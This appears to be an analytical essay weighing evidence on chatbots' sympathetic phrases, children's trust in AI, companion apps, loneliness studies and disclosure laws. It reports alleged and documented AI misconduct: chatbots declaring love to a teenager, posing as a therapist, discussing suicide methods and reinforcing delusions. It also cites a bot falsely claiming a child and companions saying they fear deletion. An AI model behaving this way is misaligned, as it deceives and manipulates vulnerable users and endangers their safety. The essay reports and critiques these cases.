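Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has interviewed people about their relationships with machines since the 1970s. She calls chatbots' sympathy "pretend empathy" because they generate their responses from the internet and not from lived experience, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023). Her 2026 book, *Artificial Intimacy*, is mostly about what happens to people who get used to pretend empathy. According to her website, the fear is that we begin to think "pretend empathy is empathy enough".

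She worries most about children. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026), an essay named after the book, retells the case of an eight-year-old boy in Chicago who uses the same phone to talk to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT, so he thinks of them as the same kind of thing. An AFP report carried by TechCentral.ie mentions interviews with parents whose children are convinced there is a person inside the phone or computer.

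A child who believes this will presumably take "I'm sorry to hear that" as he would from a person. But the parents' accounts are second-hand, and young children say many things about their toys that they only half mean. The boy's case also doesn't show whether he expects ChatGPT to be sad when he is ill, which is the most important question. He may group it with his grandmother only because both talk to him through the phone.

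For her earlier book *The Second Self* (1984), Turkle took electronic toys to children on a beach. The New Republic's *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* describes how seven-year-old Robert lost patience with a machine that played tic-tac-toe, accused it of cheating and threw it in the sand. The children then argued about whether a machine could cheat without knowing it was cheating. Six-year-old Jenny decided that it could not, because "Knowing is part of cheating."

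Jenny's point also applies to condolences, since being sorry seems to require knowing or feeling something. Turkle, quoted by Cooperman, finds that children now talk about chatbots with "no curiosity about its nature". If she is right, today's children are less likely to work out what Jenny did, and a chatbot that says it is sorry gives them less reason to try. But it is hard to be sure from one researcher's impressions of different children forty years apart. Children may ask fewer questions about chatbots because they have grown up with them.

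Turkle tells McDiarmid (2026), in *AI Chatbots Pose Unique Dangers for Young People*, that for a young child or a teenager "there is no healthy attachment to an AI companion". She contrasts this with her own use of ChatGPT. She came home from a Chekhov play with nobody to discuss it with, so she told the chatbot not to use the first person and asked it about the play's first production. She argues that children would not think to do this, because they like a machine that says "I" and tells them it is their best friend. They may then withdraw from other children, who bully and argue.

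However, "young child and teenager" covers a wide range of ages. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) cites a study in which middle school pupils called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. Nearly all the adult chatbot users whom Cao and colleagues interviewed likewise knew that the empathy was simulated and valued it anyway. Younger children seem more confused. Bhat and Long also cite research in which children attributed feelings and intentions to AI even when they called it "just a machine", and in which toddlers treated robots as playmates and became upset when the robots broke down.

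A child who correctly tells an adult that a chatbot isn't alive may still treat it as if it cares. Adults can do this too, but they have usually had human friends and know what those friends do that a chatbot doesn't. Turkle's friends, for example, brought her food when she had long COVID. A six-year-old may have no such experience to compare with a chatbot's offer of friendship.

In *‘No, Alexa, no!’* (2024), Nomisha Kurian, an education researcher then at the University of Cambridge, studied what this trust can lead to. She uses the term "empathy gap" for the distance between how understanding a chatbot sounds and how badly it may deal with a child's feelings and needs. She argues that children are especially likely to treat a chatbot as a confidant, and cites a study in which children disclosed more about their mental health to a friendly-looking robot than to an adult. Her cases include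 Amazon's Alexa suggesting that a ten-year-old try a dangerous trick with an electrical plug, and Snapchat's chatbot giving sexual advice to adults posing as a thirteen-year-old girl.

Neither incident depended on a sympathetic phrase. Alexa was asked for a challenge and found one on the web, and the challenge would have been just as dangerous in a flat voice. Kurian argues that a child who trusts a machine is more exposed to whatever else it does. Sympathetic phrases may therefore contribute to harm by increasing trust, but incidents like these can't show how much, because nobody has seen how the same children behave with a chatbot that never expresses sympathy.

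### Adults who know and respond anyway

Heavy adult users are a different case, because most of them understand what a chatbot is. Turkle calls their state of mind "dual consciousness". The New Republic describes one of her interviewees, Logan, a warehouse supervisor in his sixties who loves his Replika companion. Part of him sees the absurdity of it, and another part says, "I don't care. I like it."

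Knox and colleagues reproduce a Reddit post by a Replika user who says his companion is a program set to respond realistically. He also says that she is real to him and that he worries about what will become of her if he can no longer talk to her. He had not spoken to her in the day or so since this occurred to him, because he did not know how to face her. A person can evidently know that a chatbot is a program and still feel obliged to it as if it could be hurt.

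In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, Turkle recalls speaking at her college reunion in June 2024. Seventy-one of her classmates had died since the last one. She held up her phone and told ChatGPT that she was finding the event difficult and had not slept. A warm male voice replied, "Sherry, that is very hard. Be sure you are taking care of yourself." She had been practising with the program for days, but the reply still surprised her. She then explained to her classmates why chatbots cannot know or hear anyone. Over the next few days, they asked her to help them install it.

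Most critics of sympathetic phrases would accept what the voice said at the reunion. It described her situation, gave sensible advice and did not claim to feel anything. Yet its tone suggested concern, and some people in the room who had lost a partner or were ill evidently wanted the same for themselves. If Turkle's classmates were at risk of mistaking the machine's attention for care, changing its words would not have protected them.

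It is also unclear how much heavy users are harmed by believing in a chatbot's sympathy. Brian, a 45-year-old financial consultant in Turkle's book, keeps his Replika companion, Kahlia, open on a screen while he works. When his girlfriend complained that he was emotionally unavailable, he asked Kahlia whether she had a point. He trusted the chatbot over his girlfriend because she had a stake in the quarrel and the chatbot had no feelings. Brian may have made a serious mistake by overrating a machine's judgement, but he did so because he knew that Kahlia didn't care about him.

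In *Die Speichelleckerei wird uns umbringen*, the reviewer for the German newspaper taz asks what is so bad about many of the book's cases, such as an older woman in a nursing home who would rather talk to a robot than to nobody. Turkle answers in the Harvard Gazette's *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?* (2026) that people can sustain each other in a way a machine can't, and that users start to measure the people around them against a companion that never objects. When users tell her "I feel so heard", she replies that nobody is hearing them. Her argument is about what users are missing, and it applies more strongly to someone who has stopped seeing friends than to the woman in the nursing home.

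She also makes the factual claim, quoted by Cooperman, that "in case after case" chatbots "optimized for empathy and engagement did the most harm", because they overlooked paranoia and treated violent language as a sign of strength. Case studies are poor evidence of which chatbots do the most harm. An author who collects stories of harm will find many affectionate chatbots in them, because people with serious troubles seek those out, and she will miss the users who were helped.

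Two studies offer some independent support for the mechanism she describes. Bhat and Long gave six chatbots the same ten prompts in early 2025, and report that Character.AI and Replika sometimes responded warmly to messages about violence. One of them ran and analysed all the conversations, and they note that their audit can't show how any reply affects a user. Lerman and Chu, in *Artificial Intimacy*, looked at more than 30,000 snippets of chatbot conversation that people had posted on Reddit, and found that the chatbots indulged and reinforced whatever users wanted. People post the exchanges that strike them as remarkable, so the snippets may make such behaviour look more common than it is. In both studies, as in the Brown session about the father, the problem is that the chatbot agrees with the user, and a chatbot can endorse a delusion without claiming to feel anything.

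### Relief that lasts an evening

Julian De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, has found that lonely people feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot designed to be caring. On the Harvard Gazette's podcast, *'Harvard Thinking'*, he explained that the effect recurred each time over a week of daily use, and that the loneliest people got the most relief. But the effect did not build up, and people were no less lonely at the start of the second day than at the start of the first.

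In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and his co-authors found that a session with a chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos did. The relief went along with a feeling of being heard. Turkle tells people that this feeling is mistaken. If she is right, at least part of the benefit may come from a false impression. But the impression may equally be partly true, since a chatbot that answers what someone wrote has in a limited sense taken it in.

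The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein, another guest on the podcast, thought the finding sounded like an addictive technology: a lonely person feels better after using it, wakes up lonely and uses it again. He also pointed out that very wealthy companies have reason to encourage this pattern. But eating a meal or talking to a friend can also bring relief that is gone by the next day. To show dependence, researchers would need evidence that people need more and more of the chatbot, fail to cut down, or give up other company to use it, and a week is too short to observe most of that. A chatbot might also lift someone's mood while leaving them less connected to other people, which researchers would miss if they asked only how the person felt straight afterwards.

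The largest randomised study of dependence so far came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025. Cathy Fang and her colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Compared with people who chose their own topics, those who discussed personal matters became slightly lonelier but tended to become less dependent on the chatbot, which is not what we would expect if intimate talk led to dependence.

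The researchers' better-known finding is that higher daily use went along with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and with less socialising, as reported in Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots, Research Finds*. The researchers assigned participants a voice and a topic but let them decide how long to talk, so the finding doesn't show that chatbots caused these problems, although the headline suggests they did. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot for longer. Something else, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city halfway through the month, could also cause both.

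The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. Gizmodo reports that people who were lonely at the start felt worse at the end, but some of them might have felt worse after four weeks whatever they did. Companies could still reasonably look for users at risk among the heaviest ones, whether heavy use causes their problems or results from them. Perry, who was also on the podcast, said that nobody yet knows the long-term effects of such relationships.

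### What the families allege

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's death by suicide. Their complaints are allegations, written by one side to persuade a court.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had grown attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that it told him it loved him. She also alleged that it presented itself as a real person, a licensed therapist and an adult lover. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial tested these claims. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son. They allege that ChatGPT told him it had seen his darkest thoughts and was "still your friend", and that it drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

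If the families are right about what the chatbots wrote, the chatbots expressed care. But a declaration of love to a 14-year-old, repeated over months by a character with a name and a face, has very little in common with "I'm sorry to hear that". The gravest allegations concern other failures, which would make a chatbot dangerous even if it never expressed sympathy. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods of suicide, and Garcia alleges sexual conversations with a child. taz reports that in the cases of suicidal teenagers described in Turkle's book, the chatbots did not dissuade them or alert anyone, and some discussed methods.

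Expressed care might still have played a part. The families' theory is that a child who feels a chatbot understands him best will confide in it instead of in people who could have helped. This is plausible, and a jury could accept it in a particular case, but the conversations can't confirm it. They don't show what the same child would have done if the chatbot had answered kindly without claiming to love him or be his friend. Knox and colleagues write that relationships with AI companions "allegedly" caused some suicides "in part", which is about as much as the public record supports.

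### Separating the phrase from the product

Sympathetic phrases are a small part of what a companion app does, and any of the other parts could explain why a heavy user becomes attached. Besides the constant availability and long memory that Voinea and colleagues describe, the companion has a name and a face. Some companions message the user first, and some, according to reports that Knox and colleagues cite, describe themselves as hurt or afraid when a user talks of deleting them. A human friendship changes or ends when someone moves away or marries, whereas a companion can continue for as long as the company keeps it running.

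Knox and colleagues say a companion chatbot harms someone if it leaves him worse off than he would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. They acknowledge that most of the causal links they draw between a product's design and its effects on people are untested hypotheses. Finding out whether sympathetic phrases cause harm would require the narrower comparison already suggested for clinic patients, between the same help with and without those phrases.

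None of the studies above made that comparison. De Freitas compared a caring chatbot with other ways of passing the time, Fang varied the voice and the topic, and Heinz compared a therapy chatbot with a waiting list. The Brown psychologists reviewed sessions in which sympathetic phrases appeared alongside lectures, misplaced agreement and missed crises.

It is hard to guess how hearing sympathetic phrases repeatedly would affect people. Each night, the phrases might slightly strengthen a user's feeling that somebody cares, until he stops calling his sister, even though he knows perfectly well what a chatbot is. Or they might lose their effect, since most people would probably read past the fortieth "I'm so sorry to hear that", as they do with "Dear Sir". A study with one reply per person can't show which of these happens.

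An experiment to measure the effect of sympathetic phrases would last several months and enrol people who already turn to a chatbot in distress, such as the recently bereaved or patients waiting for therapy. Everyone would get the same model, with the same advice and the same emergency procedure. For a randomly chosen half, software would remove only the sympathetic phrases before each reply appeared. Within each half, some people would get a plain assistant and others a companion that has a name and a long memory and often messages the user first. The researchers could then see what the phrases do in a plain assistant and in a companion, and whether the companion's other features matter more.

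Researchers comparing a sympathetic chatbot with a plainer version would need to record more than how people felt after each conversation. They would also need to record loneliness on days without the chatbot, how many friends and relatives each person had spoken to that week, failed attempts to cut down, and whether people waiting for therapy still went when their turn came. They should also follow people who stop using the chatbot, because counting only those who stayed would miss what happened to the rest. Some would abandon the plainer version because it seemed cold, and they might then be better off because they rang a friend, or worse off because they had nobody to ring.

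A study would need about 800 people to finish it to detect a small effect of the phrase, a fifth of a standard deviation. Testing whether the phrase has a different effect in a companion than in a plain assistant would take about four times as many people for a difference of the same size, because it compares two uncertain differences. A study that large is expensive for a university but not for a company with millions of users, which can change its chatbot's wording in an afternoon.

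Trials with adults raise real ethical difficulties but can be acceptable if participants know they are in a trial, clinicians watch for signs of danger, and the researchers stop the trial if one group does badly. But no ethics committee should let a researcher spend months persuading six-year-olds that a machine is sorry for them. A short session with a parent present would be acceptable. The child would tell a chatbot about a lost toy, hear a reply with or without "I'm so sorry", and then be asked whether the chatbot will still be sad tomorrow.

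## Wordings that comfort without claiming a feeling

Critics object to phrases such as "My heart breaks for you" because they claim a feeling, while defenders value the comfort they give. If a chatbot could comfort people without claiming a feeling, the two sides would have much less to disagree about. One candidate is "That must be very hard," which describes the user's situation and doesn't mention the speaker. But such wordings may comfort people less, and only experiments can show whether they do.

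### A health chatbot that was sorry to hear it

Liu and Sundar (2018), in *Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?*, ran the first direct test. Their chatbot gave medical information about a sensitive personal problem, either as plain advice or with one of three kinds of expression added. Penn State's *Empathetic machines favored by skeptics but might creep out believers* gives examples of each:

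- Sympathy: "I am sorry to hear that."
- Cognitive empathy: "That issue can be quite disturbing."
- Affective empathy: "I understand your anxiety about the situation."

In one experiment, 158 people read a dialogue between the chatbot and a user. In the other, 88 people talked with the chatbot themselves. Both groups preferred sympathy or empathy to plain advice. Sympathy and affective empathy worked best. Sundar said cognitive empathy "did not quite work" because it sounded detached and almost antiseptic.

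This may not count against "That must be very hard", even though that phrase also expresses cognitive empathy, because the labels are misleading. "I understand your anxiety" claims to understand a feeling, not to share it, so most psychologists would call it cognitive empathy too. It differs from "That issue can be quite disturbing" because it is about the user. The other sentence is about the problem in general, and is slightly alarming to hear from a health service. "That must be very hard" at least addresses the person who is suffering, so it might have done better.

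Liu and Sundar also found that people who doubted machines could have social or emotional abilities liked the expressions most, while participants who thought machines could have emotions reacted badly. Liu thinks the doubters took the expressions as courtesies. If this is right, "I am sorry to hear that" comforted people who did not believe the chatbot was sorry, rather than those most likely to take it literally. This supports the politeness view and weakens the idea that the comfort depends on a mistake.

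However, the 88 participants were split across four versions, with about 22 people for each. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect only a difference about as large as the pooled gap between ChatGPT and health workers, which was 0.87 standard deviations. Dividing the participants by belief makes the groups smaller still. The chatbot also predates today's models by several years. In 2018 sympathy from a program was new, and some of the sceptics may simply have been impressed by the novelty. Users now see such phrases all the time, in sentences a model has composed for them.

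*Why Consumers Prefer Chatbots' Simulated Empathy* (2026) reports four more recent experiments that point the same way. In them, 1,435 people imagined good or bad events, for example at work or in a lottery, and told either a chatbot or a human about them. Some got a reply with false empathy. People preferred false empathy from the chatbot to false empathy from the human because they expected the chatbot to feel less. The researchers infer that telling people the empathy is simulated does not put them off. But an insincere human is a weak comparison, and imagining a disappointment is very different from having one.

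### Customers who did not want to be understood

Companies use sympathetic phrases most often when something has gone wrong with an order or a bill, and in those situations the phrases can backfire. Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang ran three experiments for *MIS Quarterly*, one with a live chatbot built on a language model. The chatbots acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions, much as an employee might by saying "I share your frustration", according to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026). Customers often responded with reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their control or oversteps a boundary. They thought the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the service. The university's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) adds that empathy from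 a human employee still helped.

The researchers attribute this reaction to customers' dislike of the idea that a machine could recognise and respond to their emotions at all. A critic of sympathetic phrases might instead blame the chatbot's claim to share their frustration, since that is a claim to a feeling. If the researchers are right, removing the word "I" would not help, because "That must be frustrating" also shows that the machine has recognised an emotion. Customers might prefer a refund without any comment on their mood.

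The same researchers, Han, Yin and Zhang, had earlier proposed in *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* (2022) that a chatbot seems warmer when it sympathises with a customer's bad experience, but less competent when it sympathises over its own failure. Their laboratory experiments gave suggestive evidence for both. The man with the phone contract is closer to the first case, because a death in the family is not the phone company's failure. He is also not angry with anyone, as far as the company knows.

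Other marketing researchers have reached different conclusions. *The impact of chatbot empathy and emotional tone on consumer satisfaction* (2026) recommends making empathy a core feature of AI customer service, while Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée (2025), in *Empathic chatbots*, call earlier findings mixed. Some of the disagreement probably comes from customers' expectations. In Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022), Zhang says that the effect of a chatbot's positive emotion depends on the type of relationship customers expect from it. Human-like design may matter as well as wording. Saïd Business School's *Latest FOMI's study on humanised chatbots* describes research in which human-like chatbots made angry customers angrier.

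When a chatbot mentions a user's feeling, it seems to do better by naming it precisely. Septianto (2026), in *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service*, describes an experiment in which a robot told customers either "I understand you are feeling angry" or "I understand you are feeling bad". Customers preferred the more exact version and thought the robot more emotionally competent. This is compatible with the *MIS Quarterly* result, because the experiment compared two ways of naming an emotion, and a robot that named none might have done better than either. Other work by Septianto and his colleagues found that customers felt more relief when they typed to a chatbot than when they spoke to a voicebot, perhaps because typing gave them time to cool down. Some of a user's comfort may therefore come from the pace of the exchange rather than from the chatbot's sympathetic words.

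### Sorry, and why it happened

Researchers have also compared several ways for a chatbot to apologize. The philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, who called chatbot apologies bullshit, worked with colleagues at IBM and the University at Albany to find out which ones people like. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), they showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot gave a user a wrong booking time, an invented reference or career advice based on her sex. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies, each followed by the same correction.

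| Apology | Wording after the wrong booking time | Rank: wrong time | Rank: invented reference | Rank: biased advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | "I'm sorry", then the chatbot explains that it overlooked a time zone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Empathic | "I'm so sorry", then it recognises the confusion and inconvenience | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rote | "I'm sorry" | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The differences after the invented reference were small enough to be due to chance. After the wrong booking time, the differences were clear, and people preferred an explanation to sympathy. After the biased advice, they preferred sympathy, partly because the explanation blamed the training data, which sounded to some like an excuse.

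For condolences, the reasons people gave matter more than the rankings. About a quarter of those who chose an empathic apology said that it acknowledged the effect of the mistake, and about as many called it sincere and warm. Among those who rejected one, about 14% complained of unnecessary information, and only 2% mentioned simulated or false emotions. The empathic version said little about the chatbot's own feelings beyond "so sorry" and otherwise described what had happened to Alice. It resembles "That must be very hard" at least as much as "My heart breaks for you".

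Beliefs about chatbots mattered in much the same way as in Liu and Sundar's study. People who thought chatbots had less agency, meaning less ability to think, plan or understand others, were somewhat more likely to choose the empathic apology. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that these people want social warmth to make up for what the machine lacks. It is equally possible that they see "I'm so sorry" as good manners.

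Every version began with "sorry", so the experiment can't show what would happen if a chatbot dropped the word. Participants were also judging somebody else's conversation, and Alice was always content in the end. There is nothing to explain when a chatbot offers condolences, so the closest thing to an explanation for the bereaved user may be a line about why the company needs a death certificate, which could keep him from feeling that a stranger doubts his word.

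### Messages that call for no sympathy

A chatbot could also sympathise only when the occasion calls for it. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) point out that most research on empathetic chatbots assumes that empathy is always welcome. They list cues for judging whether a patient's question calls for an emotional reaction, such as warmth or concern. Strong distress, serious symptoms and worry about a relative call for one, while routine health questions, neutral descriptions of symptoms and hypothetical questions do not. They use separate cues to judge whether the reply should show an understanding of the patient's feelings or circumstances.

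Two people then applied the list to 1,296 real questions, after practising on 200 others. The researchers chose people who were not clinicians because they wanted the patient's point of view. The two still disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether an emotional reaction was called for, and nearly a third of the time on whether to show understanding. A chatbot following the same list would therefore often sympathise with somebody who wanted only a dosage, or answer briskly when somebody was frightened. The researchers say that one of the persistent difficulties is recognising distress that the patient only implies.

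The list is for health questions, but it also works for the phone contract. The user asks for facts, but he has mentioned that his father died on Tuesday, so some acknowledgement fits. If he returns an hour later to ask whether a scanned certificate will do, the chatbot can just answer. A person at a counter would probably do the same. Getting one condolence instead of five also gives the user less reason to think that the chatbot is grieving with him.

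People who have longer conversations with chatbots also care about more than sympathetic wording. In *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of how users perceive empathy in such conversations, one participant said that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". Another had come to want a subtler empathy, with the chatbot adapting its answers and their layout to the user's feelings. Participants also thought that empathy sometimes meant asking a question before giving advice. A chatbot can do all of this without mentioning itself. For the bereaved user, it might write a short list with the most urgent call at the top, or ask whether he needs to keep the number for a while because his father's voice is on the answering machine.

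### Chatbots that present themselves as tools

Michal Luria would go further and remove humanlike cues from the whole conversation. In *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (2025), she objects to chatbots that appear to type or pause in thought, write "Ouch!" or "I remember", or tell users how much they enjoy talking to them. She cites a Meta chatbot that told a Facebook group it had a gifted and disabled child. She thinks a companion chatbot can support someone emotionally without saying "I also feel that way sometimes". She compares this to engineers building robots that don't look human so that people see them as tools.

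Claims about children and past feelings are easy to reject because they are false and a helpful reply doesn't need them. "I'm sorry to hear that" is harder. Luria's principle would probably exclude it, since it suggests an emotion, but Liu and Sundar found that people like it better than plain advice. Luria cautiously claims that chatbots can be less human-like "without necessarily compromising function and benefit", but she offers no trial to support this.

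Some experiments show that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI systems that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking ones raised every measure of attachment, including how much people relied on the AI between sessions, even as people came to enjoy the conversations less. But people felt comfortable telling the AI personal things in all conditions, so a more reserved manner would not stop them from confiding in it. The researchers also note that healthy human relationships deepen after the novelty wears off, so growing attachment need not be bad.

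Inc. Russia describes experiments that come closer to testing wording. Shafali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Katariya showed 167 students chatbot dialogues that were either full of empathetic phrases and emojis or dry and mechanical. After the empathetic dialogues, students rated their psychological well-being higher but showed less desire to keep up with people in real life. Both effects were stronger in students who felt closer to the chatbot. In a second experiment, with 350 students, an avatar that seemed to be in the room also strengthened both effects. If the result holds outside the laboratory, plainer wording would comfort users less but leave them more willing to see their friends. However, the students were reading scripts, and the emojis may account for part of the result.

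Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, warns in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* (2026) that people who hear a machine describe its suffering and desires will start to campaign for its rights, and that society will split over the question. He wants developers to design their products so that they don't seem conscious, and he calls for shared norms and national laws on how AI presents itself. He says a system's behavior should keep reminding users that it is not a sentient being, and that it must never say it suffers.

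*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) gives some support to the first step in Suleyman's argument. It reports that people felt more for a chatbot that expressed more emotion, with a large gap in affective empathy of nearly one standard deviation. But feeling for a chatbot during an experiment is far from demanding rights for it. Suleyman is also mainly concerned with chatbots that talk about their own troubles, whereas "I'm sorry to hear that" is about the user's. Still, his list of features that create the illusion includes emotionally resonant language and empathetic personalities, so a strict reading would cover the "I'm really sorry to hear that" that his own company's chatbot, Copilot, wrote to the user who had lost $130.

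His proposal also assumes that chatbots feel nothing, which he states as a fact. Anyone who thinks the question is open will see a problem with training a chatbot to deny having feelings. "That must be very hard" avoids this problem because it makes no claim about whether the chatbot has feelings.

### Reminders and the law

Another remedy is to keep the phrases but remind users that they are talking to a chatbot. Several jurisdictions now require some disclosure. According to *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), New York law requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not a person and "is unable to feel human emotion". California passed a similar law in October 2025 that focuses more narrowly on minors. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing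 with an AI system, unless that is obvious. China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, also require providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI.

New York's notice is the most relevant to sympathetic phrases because it covers feeling as well as identity. A companion chatbot could still write "My heart breaks for you," but the next reminder would contradict it. A phone company's help desk probably wouldn't count as a companion platform, so the bereaved user might receive condolences there without any notice about emotions.

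Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University and Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee doubt that reminders work. Campos-Castillo told Higley that no clear evidence shows reminders stop people from becoming attached, and that people who feel connected to chatbots already know they are not human. This is true of the users whose remarks appear in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) and of nearly all the people Cao and colleagues interviewed. Luria makes the same point about disclosure.

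Campos-Castillo also thinks reminders could do harm. Some people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder might encourage them to confide more and grow more attached. Others may feel sad when told that their companion is artificial, which could be dangerous for someone with nobody else to turn to. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* adds that the risk probably depends on the subject and is lower in less emotional conversations.

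These arguments come from research on attachment and disclosure, and the two researchers offer them as reasons to study reminders before relying on them. The worry about distress is more convincing, because the other holds only if reminders make people confide more and confiding more deepens their attachment. Neither argument shows that reminders are useless to children or to the minority who think a chatbot feels something. Telling users once, at the start, that the chatbot has no feelings would avoid most of the danger of interrupting them when they are most distressed, but they would have to remember it later when the chatbot writes something kind.

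### The four replies again

Of the four openings to the bereaved user, "My heart breaks for you" has the least support. The chatbots that annoyed customers in the *MIS Quarterly* experiments mirrored negative feelings in a similar way, and Rubin's participants valued shared feeling much less when they thought it came from an AI. None of these experiments tested such a strong phrase on a bereaved person, and some people might find it consoling. But a company that used it in an ordinary assistant would be making the strongest claim to feeling of the four, for a benefit that no one has shown.

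"I understand what you are going through" has a mixed record. Liu and Sundar's "I understand your anxiety about the situation" was among the wordings that did best, and Septianto's customers liked a robot that named their anger, but both sentences referred to a particular feeling. The user with the phone contract hasn't mentioned one, so the chatbot would be guessing, and many people would think it was claiming to have been bereaved itself. Repeating something he did say would be safer, for example that it has been only a few days since Tuesday.

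"I'm sorry to hear that" is the only one of the four that Liu and Sundar tested almost word for word, and it did better than plain advice. The people who liked it best seem to have taken it as a courtesy, as its defenders hope users will. Those who believed that machines could have emotions disliked it, so it may be a poor choice for them, though a chatbot can't easily tell who they are. On this evidence, it is reasonable for a chatbot to use one such phrase before giving practical help, but the experiments did not test repeating such phrases many times to the same user.

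"That must be very hard" is the easiest wording to defend as honest because it claims no feeling, but the case that it comforts is weaker. Rubin's results suggest that people would rate it only slightly lower for coming from a machine, and Ashktorab's participants liked an apology that recognised what the mistake had done to the user. But the closest wording in Liu and Sundar's study had little effect, and customers in the *MIS Quarterly* experiments disliked a machine that noticed their emotions at all. "It's only been a few days, so there's no rush with most of this" might comfort him more, if the company really does allow him time, because it is useful as well as kind.

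To compare the four openings directly, researchers would tell recently bereaved volunteers that they were talking to a chatbot, then give them all the same practical advice, preceded by one of the openings or none. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two openings would take about 2,000 people across the five versions, and comparing every pair reliably would take more. If "That must be very hard" comforted people as much as "I'm sorry to hear that", developers would have little reason to keep the second phrase, which claims a feeling.
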